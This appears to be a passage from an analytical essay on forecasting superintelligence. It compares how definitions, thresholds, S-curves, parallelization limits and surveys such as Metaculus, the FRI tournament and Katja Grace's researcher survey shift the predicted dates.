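For a speed-up of 1.9, the share is 47 percent. If only 80 percent of the extra speed came from AI, the speed-up due to AI is 1.72 and the share is 42 percent. Even a threefold speed-up, which METR would not have found surprising, requires 67 percent. These figures are minimums because they assume that AI does its part instantly and that only research time sets the pace. Still, Anthropic could have doubled its pace while people did about half of the work.

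METR's estimate also reveals little about whether the gaps are closing. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that much of the evidence involves tasks with clear answers. An index of such tasks could rise twice as fast as before while the models stayed weak at planning and software design. Epoch AI's November test, in which no model met the standard for an employee on any task, suggests considerable gaps remained. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Google's result was less dramatic, but the company was assessing itself.

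### The claim that superintelligence is already here

Smith thinks people who are waiting for AI to close the last gaps have missed the arrival of superintelligence. In an essay republished by Asia Times, he says that a hundred years ago most people would probably have counted fast calculation and a good memory as part of intelligence. When computers surpassed people at both, people began to use the word for whatever machines still couldn't do. If they keep doing this, the remaining tasks will always seem to be the ones that matter. After the Jacobian result, he wrote on Noahpinion that AGI or ASI, whichever you call it, "is certainly here", though its abilities are uneven in different ways from people's.

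Clifford Sosin, whom Smith quotes, suggests an informal test in which a person talks to Claude Fable 5 for an hour, then to their ten smartest friends, and judges which of them is smarter.

One reader of the earlier essay objected on Noahpinion that superintelligence means a more powerful version of general intelligence, which is the flexibility to use any information towards any kind of goal. The reader argued that an AI that falls well below human level at many common-sense tasks lacks that flexibility, however good it is at mathematics. A theoretical physicist in the same discussion, who had spent months on a project with GPT-5.2, said that it could do in minutes some things that would take a doctoral student days, but that it needed close supervision because it also made foolish assumptions no human would make. Another reader asked why the physicist didn't just tell the AI to do his job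 if it was superintelligent.

The critics are right about the definition. Smith keeps the requirement of high ability and relaxes the requirement of breadth. He can't drop breadth altogether, because a pocket calculator would then qualify, and he accepts that calculators were too narrow. He therefore needs a cut-off somewhere between one skill and all of them, but he doesn't give one. A coverage definition sets a cut-off, such as 99 percent of tasks. The AI of 2026 is not superintelligent at that threshold, since the best published score on the Remote Labor Index's freelance projects was about 16 percent.

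Smith argues more convincingly that AI could transform the economy without closing the gaps in its abilities. His example is the German company Zeiss, which makes mirrors so smooth that if one were the size of Germany, its biggest bump would be a millimetre high. Nobody can write down how Zeiss does it, because the knowledge consists of countless small tricks spread among its employees. An AI that had only read about glassmaking would fail at this work. But Smith imagines factories that use smart glasses and sensors to record everything their workers do. An AI would use the recordings to suggest small changes, most of which would fail, but some would be kept. The AI would not have to be a better craftsman than anyone in the factory, because it would make up for the missing skill with an enormous amount of data and trial and error.

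He also concedes that very little has changed so far. People have kept their jobs, and productivity growth has been decent but unremarkable. Bottlenecks in the missing tasks would explain this, but so would other things. The writer Ruxandra Teslo blames governance and other frictions. François Chollet, an AI researcher who designs tests of machine intelligence, suspects that intelligence itself has diminishing returns. He compares raising it to making a ball rounder, which makes less difference as the ball approaches a perfect sphere. Sosin argues that a better reasoner can fill in the gaps between known facts but can't produce new ones, which must come from contact with the world.

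If Sosin is right, winning the last 1 percent of tasks might make little difference. Much of the time left in a project would be spent waiting for a crop to ripen or a patient to recover. People have no advantage over AI in this waiting, so an AI could reach 100 percent coverage and still not finish the project any sooner.

### Whether automated research would close the gaps

Even a serious gap might not last long. According to *From AGI to ASI*, tasks that still need humans could become economic bottlenecks, which would increase the pressure to automate them. If AI could do AI research by itself, companies might have it work on its own weaknesses, and each improved system would build the next one faster. Growth could then become hyperbolic, meaning that the growth rate rises as the quantity grows. If the first doubling took a year and each later doubling took half as long as the one before,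 an unlimited number of doublings would fit into two years. The paper adds that real-world growth typically slows long before that.

In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) takes METR's findings as a sign that this process may be close. He writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, and that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. He allows that the estimates could be wrong or bottlenecks could still appear. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on a workshop at a Georgetown University research centre, found no consensus among specialists on how rapid or important the automation of AI research is likely to be.

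Automated research might also improve AI mainly where it is already strong. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that automating research and development is not sufficient for superintelligence. The title refers to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people make it their target. An automated laboratory can run thousands of experiments to raise a score on coding or mathematics, where a computer marks the answers. Improving an AI's legal strategy or its choice of research projects also requires a way to tell better from worse, but testers have no reference answers in those areas. AI may still trail humans on some tasks because nobody knows how to score them.

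Progress could also slow if there isn't enough useful work for extra researchers. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a July report for Epoch AI, contrasts producing goods with producing ideas. A company can make twice as many cars by doubling its workers and machines, but a laboratory that does the same research twice gains almost nothing from the second copy of the discovery. More researchers speed up progress only as far as they can divide the work into different useful parts, do the parts at the same time and put the results together.

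Conventional models of growth allow for diminishing returns, but they still assume that enough researchers could make progress as fast as anyone liked. Trammell considers this implausible. However many of today's engineers joined a robot factory, they could not double its productivity within ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them over several rounds. He therefore treats the ability to use many researchers at once as a technology in its own right, "parallelization technology", which includes accurate simulators and software that coordinates teams of AI agents. In his model, the scarcer of the two inputs determines the pace:

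effective research = min(researchers, researchers the laboratory can use at once)

A laboratory that has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 10,000 of them gets the work of 10,000. The consequences depend on how quickly the number it can coordinate grows.

| Growth in the number of researchers a laboratory can use at once | Result once AI does the research |
|---|---|
| At least as fast as the number of researchers | Progress explodes, as in conventional models |
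| Slower than the number of researchers, but faster than technology in general | Progress explodes, but more slowly |
| Only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth | Progress may be faster than before, but doesn't keep accelerating |

Trammell gives two reasons why the number is limited at any given moment. First, experiments have serial depth, meaning that many computations can't start until earlier ones have finished. If each new generation of AI takes 60 days of thought and 30 days of training runs that must follow one another, unlimited researchers could cut the 90 days to 30 at best. Faster chips would shorten the training runs, but more chips of the same speed would not. Second, researchers have to learn from each other's results and avoid repeating each other's work. This is easier for AI because new copies start with everything the others know, and Trammell expects a large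 one-off gain when machines take over from people. But copies tend to share the same blind spots. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

He does not conclude that these limits will prevent or even delay an explosion. Automated researchers could become more intelligent as well as more numerous, and later models may think in more varied ways. He argues that past rates of progress offer little evidence about what happens when there are more researchers than anyone can use, because a shortage of researchers has usually constrained progress more than these limits have. He proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and observing when additional agents stop helping.

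The limits would probably be tightest for the gaps that take longest to test. Researchers can check in a few minutes whether a new model still miscounts objects in pictures, so they can try thousands of fixes in a week. They may need a year to check whether it can run a year-long research programme, unless they can build a simulation or find early signs that reliably predict the outcome. A million agents could try a million fixes during that year, but if the best fix depended on the results, testing it would take another year.

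## How the definition changes the forecast date

The gaps that take longest to test can delay superintelligence only if its definition requires AI to close them. It is easiest to see how far a definition moves the date by comparing one forecaster's predictions for different milestones, because the forecaster's beliefs about the technology stay the same. In June 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander, whose test for superintelligence is a century of technological progress in one year, gave his odds for five milestones in Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*.

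### One forecaster, five milestones

Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs. He dates the other milestones by how many years after AGI he expects them.

| Milestone | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do 90 percent of knowledge-work jobs | By 2027 | By 2034 | By 2045 |
| AI is obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90 percent of fields | Within 1 year of AGI | Within 4 years | Within 10 years |
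| AI actually does half of knowledge-work jobs | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Not given |
| AI in charge of laboratories and factories could advance technology by a century in one year | Within 2 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |
| People have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wants to eliminate them | Within 3 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years |

The genius milestone requires AI to surpass humans by a wide margin in a certain share of fields. Alexander doesn't require one system to do this, so one AI could surpass Einstein at physics while another surpassed Mozart at music. If the definition required a single system, the forecast date would be the same or later.

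He expects this gap to be short because in many fields AI has gone from worse than a child to expert level within a few years, and the distance from expert to genius is smaller. In chess and Go, only a few years passed between AI's first wins against professionals and its defeat of every human. But he says the gap could be longer because AI has more examples to learn from within the human range than above it. An AI may also beat experts by being vastly better in some ways while still being idiotic in others, whereas genius requires many skills together.

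The century milestone depends on more than intelligence. People usually have to work with one generation of technology for a while before they have the insights that lead to the next. If each generation takes more than a year to spread, no AI could make a century's worth of progress in a year, however intelligent it was. Alexander replies that progress has already accelerated enormously, since people discovered more between 2025 and 2026 than between 4100 and 4000 BC.

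Alexander's median forecast is that AI will surpass the geniuses in four years and do half of knowledge work in ten. He therefore expects superhuman AI to arrive while people still do most office jobs. Ten years is half the time personal computers took to spread, and he attributes most of the chance of a longer wait to regulation. Two people who shared all of his beliefs could still date the arrival of superintelligence years apart if one defined it by ability and the other by employment.

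### Why medians do not add up

The median of a sum is generally not the sum of the medians, so adding Alexander's gaps to 2034 does not necessarily give his median dates for the later milestones. The sums are 2038 for surpassing the geniuses and 2044 for a century in a year. A rough calculation shows the difference for the century milestone if we treat his three AGI dates as equally likely, do the same with his three gaps, and assume that the gap does not depend on the date.

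| AGI arrives in | Gap of 2 years | Gap of 10 years | Gap of 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 2029 | 2037 | 2077 |
| 2034 | 2036 | 2044 | 2084 |
| 2045 | 2047 | 2055 | 2095 |

The median of these nine dates is 2047, three years later than the simple sum. Each delay could exceed its middle estimate by much more than it could fall short of it, so combining the two makes the median later. For the genius milestone, where the delays are less lopsided, the same method gives 2038, which happens to equal the simple sum.

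The result also depends on whether early AGI and short gaps go together. Alexander thinks they might, since AI that improves itself would shorten every wait on his list. If the earliest date always came with the shortest gap and the latest date with the longest, only 2029, 2044 and 2095 would remain, and the median would be 2044 again. In the scenario he considers most likely, AGI arrives in 2031 and AI capable of a century's progress in a year arrives in the late 2030s. Both dates are earlier than the medians, because the most likely date tends to come before the median when a distribution has a long tail of late dates.

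Eli Lifland, Kokotajlo's colleague at the AI Futures Project, warns about the same mistake in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview that predates the group's April 2026 update. His median was 2032 for AI that fully automates coding and 2035 for TED-AI, the group's name for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything. Those medians are three years apart, but his median for the gap itself was about 1.25 years. Adding 1.25 years to 2032 would give a TED-AI date nearly two years earlier than his actual median.

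### The same event in different words

Alexander's milestones are different events, so they should have different dates. But rewording can also move a forecast when the event is almost the same. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes a survey that Katja Grace first sent to leading AI researchers in 2016. Her 352 respondents, 21 percent of the people she contacted, had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two prestigious machine learning conferences. She asked about human-level AI in two ways. The AI Futures Project gives the medians from the 2023 edition.

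| Milestone | Median in 2016 | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 | 2047 |
| For any occupation, machines could be built to do the work better and more cheaply than human workers | 2138 | 2116 |

If the definitions are taken literally, the second milestone can't come after the first, because machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation better and more cheaply. The second is even slightly easier to reach, because it only requires that someone *could* build the machines. But in 2016 the researchers forecast that the second would come 77 years after the first, and in 2023 they forecast a gap of 69 years.

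Alexander's explanation is that most respondents had no settled opinion and formed one as they read. Many were experts in computer vision or factory robots who may never have considered the question in those terms. He compares them to respondents in a 2010 poll, who were more likely to support the right to serve in the military when the question said "gays" than when it said "homosexuals". The order of the questions may also have mattered. The question about all occupations followed questions about particular ones, so respondents had just been thinking about the obstacles to automating specific jobs.

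The forecast date also depends on whether people are asked for a year or a probability. Grace asked some people for the year by which a milestone had a 50 percent chance of being reached, and others for the chance that it would be reached by a given year. For one image-recognition task in the 2016 survey, the first method put the 50 percent date at 2020 and the second put it at 2026.

These results are a reason to distrust any comparison between one survey's date for "every task" and another survey's date for "all jobs". The dates for two descriptions of nearly the same event differ by 69 years, which is more than any median gap in Alexander's forecasts. This difference is little evidence of how much harder one milestone is than the other.

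### Forecasting questions with a referee

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and earn points for accuracy. Each question has published criteria for deciding when the event has happened. Its two most popular AI questions are about "weakly general" and "general" AI, and Alexander summarises their criteria. A weakly general AI has to do well on the SAT, interpret ambiguous sentences and play video games. A general AI has to match experts at answering questions in every field, solve the programming problems that employers set for job applicants, and build a Lego model. Each must also explain its choices to judges and pass a Turing test, in which the judges try to tell it from a person.

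Two further questions are about the number of months between weak AGI and superintelligence. *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be* (Metaculus, 2020) covers a superintelligent oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. *After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) covers the first superintelligent AI of any kind. The oracle figures below are from October 2025 and the rest are from 26 October 2026.

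| Event | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weakly general AI | September 2026 | September 2027 | November 2029 |
| First general AI | March 2028 | November 2030 | October 2036 |
| Months from weak AGI to a superintelligent oracle | 5 | 22 | 159 |
| Months from weak AGI to superintelligent AI | 8 | 28 | 117 |

Adding 28 months to September 2027, despite the warning about medians, would put superintelligent AI in January 2030, ten months *before* the forecast date for the first general AI. This is partly because the questions have different forecasters, about 360 for the gap and 1,900 for general AI. The definitions also contribute. A system that is far better than people at science but can't assemble a Lego set could count as superintelligent under many definitions before it met the criteria for general AI.

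A checklist also has a later forecast date than its individual items, because AI has to satisfy all of them. If AI has an even chance of meeting each of four requirements by 2028, and the chances are independent, it has only about a 6 percent chance of meeting all four by then.

The lower quartile for weakly general AI had already passed when Metaculus published the figures, so forecasters had left a quarter of the probability on dates in the past. Some had probably not updated their forecasts, and others may have thought that an existing system would qualify. The median was September 2027, as it had been in October 2025, despite a year of exceptional progress, possibly because the date depends on when somebody runs the specified tests as well as on what AI can do.

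Forecasters are far less certain about the gaps than the medians suggest. In March 2025 they gave a 15 percent chance that a superintelligent oracle would arrive more than 30 years after weak AGI, and a 3 percent chance that it would arrive within about a day. They might have disagreed about the speed of progress, what counts as a superintelligent oracle, or both.

### When Bostrom says so

Another way to settle a forecasting question is to let a named person decide. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a four-month tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting shorter-term events. One question was when Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists. Another was when "advanced AI" would arrive, as defined by fixed criteria: passing a two-hour Turing test with hostile judges, answering questions in many fields, solving interview-level programming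 problems, and learning the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play.

Hadshar, who wrote up the results with the institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5 percent chance that Bostrom would affirm AGI by 2050 and a 74.8 percent chance that he would by 2100. A straight line between those figures reaches 50 percent in about 2077, while their median for advanced AI was 2060. For the experts, the same method gives about 2056, against a median of 2046 for advanced AI. Both groups therefore expected AI to pass the tests at least ten years before Bostrom affirmed AGI.

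Relying on Bostrom's judgment avoids listing tasks or setting a share, and it produces a clear result if he makes a clear statement. But forecasters have to predict his standards as well as the technology. If he became stricter as machines improved, as people often do, the date would move later even with the same progress in AI.

A survey after the tournament added two more definitions. The table includes only people who answered the survey, although fewer of them had answered the question about Bostrom.

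| Event | Deadline | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom affirms that AGI exists | 2050 | 21% | 45.5% |
| Cheap AI fully replaces human labour, or changes the world as profoundly | 2070 | 13% | 25% |
| World output in a year exceeds the previous record by more than 15 percent | 2070 | 3.8% | 16% |

The chances fall even though the last two events have 20 more years to happen. The superforecasters thought Bostrom announcing AGI by 2050 was about five times as likely as the economy growing that fast by 2070. The comparison is imperfect because the later survey offered no reward for accuracy and respondents didn't discuss their answers. But those differences alone can't explain a fivefold gap, which is what we would expect if the superforecasters thought AI could become very capable without transforming the economy.

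### From 20 percent to 100

Each of these forecasts gives a date for one threshold. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model instead simulates how the share of tasks that AI can do rises from 20 to 100 percent. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson divides research on AI software and hardware into many tasks and connects them in a loop:

- Multiplying the computing power of a training run by the efficiency of the software gives "effective compute", which determines how many of the tasks AI can do.
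- The share of tasks that AI can do, together with the computing power available for experiments and for running the AI, determines how much research gets done.
- More research makes the software more efficient, though each improvement is harder to find than the last.
- Better software raises effective compute, so AI can do more of the tasks.

The time AI takes to go from beating humans at the first fifth of tasks to beating them at the last ones depends on how much more effective compute the last tasks require. Suppose they require 10,000 times as much, while computing power grows fourfold a year and software efficiency threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, so the transition takes log 10,000 / log 12, or 3.7 years. If help from AI doubled the pace of software progress, software efficiency would grow ninefold a year and the transition would take 2.6 years.

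Davidson's model originally gave 2040 for AGI. Computing power and software have since improved faster than he expected, and with updated figures the model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. His definition of AGI stayed the same, so the whole change came from new evidence about AI.

How long the last 1 percent takes depends on how the difficult tasks are distributed. If AI learned tasks at an even pace during those 3.7 years, it would go from 99 to 100 percent in 17 days, and the choice of threshold would barely change the forecast date. But new abilities and technologies often follow an S-curve, in which progress is slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

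### The last few percent on an S-curve

The standard S-curve is the logistic curve. If *C* is coverage, *t* the time in years and *t*₀ the time at which coverage is 50 percent, then

*C* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*t* − *t*₀)))

where *k* sets the speed. On this curve, the odds *C*/(1 − *C*) grow by the same factor every year. They are 1 at 50 percent coverage, 9 at 90 percent, 99 at 99 percent and 999 at 99.9 percent.

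If coverage rises from 50 to 90 percent in four years, the odds grow ninefold, so *k* is ln 9 / 4, or 0.549. Going from 90 to 99 percent requires the odds to grow elevenfold, which takes ln 11 / 0.549, or 4.4 years, longer than the rise from 50 to 90 percent. Reaching 99.9 percent takes another 4.2 years.

The ordinary logistic curve never reaches 100 percent, so people would always be better than AI at something. The AI Futures Project considers this unrealistic. In its August 2026 update, it models the share of coding tasks that AI has automated as a logistic curve with a ceiling above 100 percent, which makes it cross 100 percent on a definite date. The table compares the ordinary curve with one whose ceiling is 105 percent, a figure chosen only for illustration.

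| Coverage | Years after 50%, ordinary curve | Years after 50%, ceiling of 105% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 99% | 8.4 | 6.1 |
| 99.9% | 12.6 | 6.5 |
| 100% | Never | 6.6 |

Both curves start at 50 percent and reach 90 percent four years later. If the first is right, AI will reach a 99.9 percent threshold more than eight years after it reaches a 90 percent threshold. If the second is right, the gap is two and a half years.

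A few stubborn tasks can have a larger effect than the shape of the curve. Suppose tasks with a total weight of *s* never yield to AI, while the others follow the ordinary curve. The delay in reaching 99 percent is

delay = ln(0.01 / (0.01 − *s*)) / *k*

If *s* is 0.5 percent, the delay is 1.3 years. If it is 0.9 percent, the delay is 4.2 years, and at 1 percent AI never reaches the 99 percent threshold. With a threshold of 90 percent, like Alexander's, stubborn tasks with a weight of 1 percent would delay the date by only ten weeks. Choosing between 90 and 99 percent therefore also means choosing how much the date should depend on the hardest tasks.

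The exact threshold matters much less for a quantity that grows exponentially and has no ceiling nearby. The August update also uses how much AI speeds up programmers to estimate when it will automate coding. Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled their speed, that the extra speed was doubling every five months, and that full automation would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. On those figures, full automation would be about 21 months away. Raising the threshold to a 32-fold speed-up, as the group's full model suggests, adds less than four months.

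### Whether real progress follows the curve

*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee et al., 2026) provides some of the broadest evidence on how AI's success rates change. The MIT researchers took 6,648 tasks from the O\*NET database and gave examples of each to a selection from 41 language models. People with experience of the work gave more than 60,000 ratings.

A score of 7 out of 9 meant a manager could use the result without changes, 8 meant it was as good as an average worker's, and 9 meant it was better. Across all the models, 60 percent of results scored at least 7, about 50 percent at least 8, and 27 percent scored 9. The 27 percent figure is the closest to coverage, because it counts only results that beat a human's. But it compares AI with the average worker, not the best specialist. It also leaves out tasks on which a language model seemed unlikely to save even 10 percent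 of the worker's time, so AI's coverage of all work would be lower.

On tasks that take people about an hour and a half, the leading models produced usable results 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and just over 70 percent of the time in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues fitted a logistic curve and extended it. The curve puts success rates in 2030 at 88 to 97 percent for usable work and 78 to 91 percent for work better than the average worker's, depending on task length. At average quality, success would be nearly perfect by 2035. They consider these dates early because a shortage of computing power could slow progress.

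The data provide little information about the top of the curve, which matters most for a threshold of 99 percent. Most tasks have fitted success rates between 44 and 67 percent. Mertens and colleagues found similar results with one alternative curve, but they warn that other curves could give substantially different dates near the extremes. The table shows the size of this problem using patterns that all pass through 60 percent in the second quarter of 2024 and 70 percent in the third quarter of 2025.

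| Assumed pattern | Reaches 90% | Reaches 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises by 8 percentage points a year | 2028 | 2029 |
| S-curve with a ceiling of 105% | 2029 | 2032 |
| Ordinary S-curve | 2029 | 2036 |
| Failures fall by a quarter every 15 months | 2030 | 2040 |

The forecast dates under the four patterns span about two years when the threshold is 90 percent of tasks, but eleven years when it is 99 percent. Two forecasters with the same data and definition could therefore disagree by a decade because one expects the last failures to be easier to remove.

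Mertens and colleagues also asked whether AI advances in "crashing waves" or as a "rising tide". In a crashing wave, AI goes quickly from nearly always failing to nearly always succeeding on a narrow group of tasks, then on the next group. In a rising tide, success rates increase gradually on most tasks at once. Their results fit a rising tide better. AI's success rate is only about 7 percentage points lower on tasks that take people ten times as long, and newer models improved by similar amounts on short and long tasks. METR's tests show a much steeper drop as tasks get longer, possibly because they consist mainly of programming and research problems with definite answers.

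Coverage can jump suddenly even when success rates rise gradually across all tasks, as in a rising tide. If AI's success rate on every task rose from 45 to 55 percent in one year, and a win meant succeeding more than half the time, coverage would go from zero to 100 percent that year. Under a stricter rule, such as 99 successes in 100, the jump would come much later. With crashing waves, individual occupations would change abruptly while total coverage climbed steadily.

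The MIT figures can't show which of these would happen, because they pool many tasks and models. A success rate of 60 percent could mean that AI always succeeds at 60 percent of tasks, or that it succeeds 60 percent of the time at all of them. The averages for different kinds of work are fairly close, from 50 percent for legal tasks to 69 percent for installation and repair, but tasks within each group may vary more.

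### Disagreement about words and about AI

Definitions explain only part of the spread in forecasts. In the 2023 remote-jobs debate, participants gave medians of 4, 13 and 40 years for the same event. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and experts used the same criteria for advanced AI, but their medians were 14 years apart.

Lifland and Kokotajlo work together on the same model and use the same definitions, so comparing their forecasts shows how much dates can vary when the definition stays the same. In the AXRP interview, Lifland gave 2030 as Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI, five years before his own median of 2035. That gap is larger than the four years between Lifland's dates for the easiest and hardest of these milestones, automated coding in 2032 and ASI in 2036.

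In response to new evidence, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028 and made Lifland's earlier by a similar amount. By August, according to a reader's comment to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI was November 2028.

Forecasts changed more in November, because METR found that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, which is roughly when a company would rather rely entirely on AI researchers than on the best human researchers working without AI. Earlier in the year, Lifland had put automated coding, an easier milestone, in 2032. Changes in his beliefs about AI had therefore moved his dates by at least five years in less than twelve months, more than the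 four years between his medians for automated coding and ASI.

Part of that change may still come from definitions. Since August, the group's forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no deliberate slowdown. The previous published method implied an allowance for such slowdowns, though some members had been ignoring them. Readers who expect governments to intervene would need to add time to the new dates, and comparisons with older dates need to account for the changed assumption.

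Metaculus offers a similar comparison. Another reader who commented on the August update wrote that Metaculus's median for AGI was February 2033 on 4 September. If that refers to the question about general AI, the median had moved more than two years earlier by 26 October, while the criteria presumably stayed the same.

Predictions with definite answers give the best evidence that forecasters disagree about AI itself. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when those leaders promised something within six months, expecting it in six to 18 months would have worked quite well.

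His own forecasts were also too slow. He had expected AI to score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026, but it reached 94 percent by September. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of the year, but by his count it was already $100 billion in July. The definition of "superintelligence" can't explain these errors, because neither benchmark scores nor revenue depend on it.

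Experts had made a similar mistake in Grace's 2022 survey. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey closed and, according to the judges Alexander cites, achieved five of the milestones. The experts' median forecasts had put those five milestones four to ten years away. They also expected that AI would not play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker until 2027, although a program had already beaten a former champion in 2019.

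Todd's results are a reason to give less weight to forecasters who expected slow progress, but the results cover only 18 months and only things AI companies were working hard to improve. A forecaster who badly underestimated benchmark scores in 2026 could still be right that the last 1 percent of tasks will take decades, because those may be tasks that no benchmark includes and no company has learned to train for.
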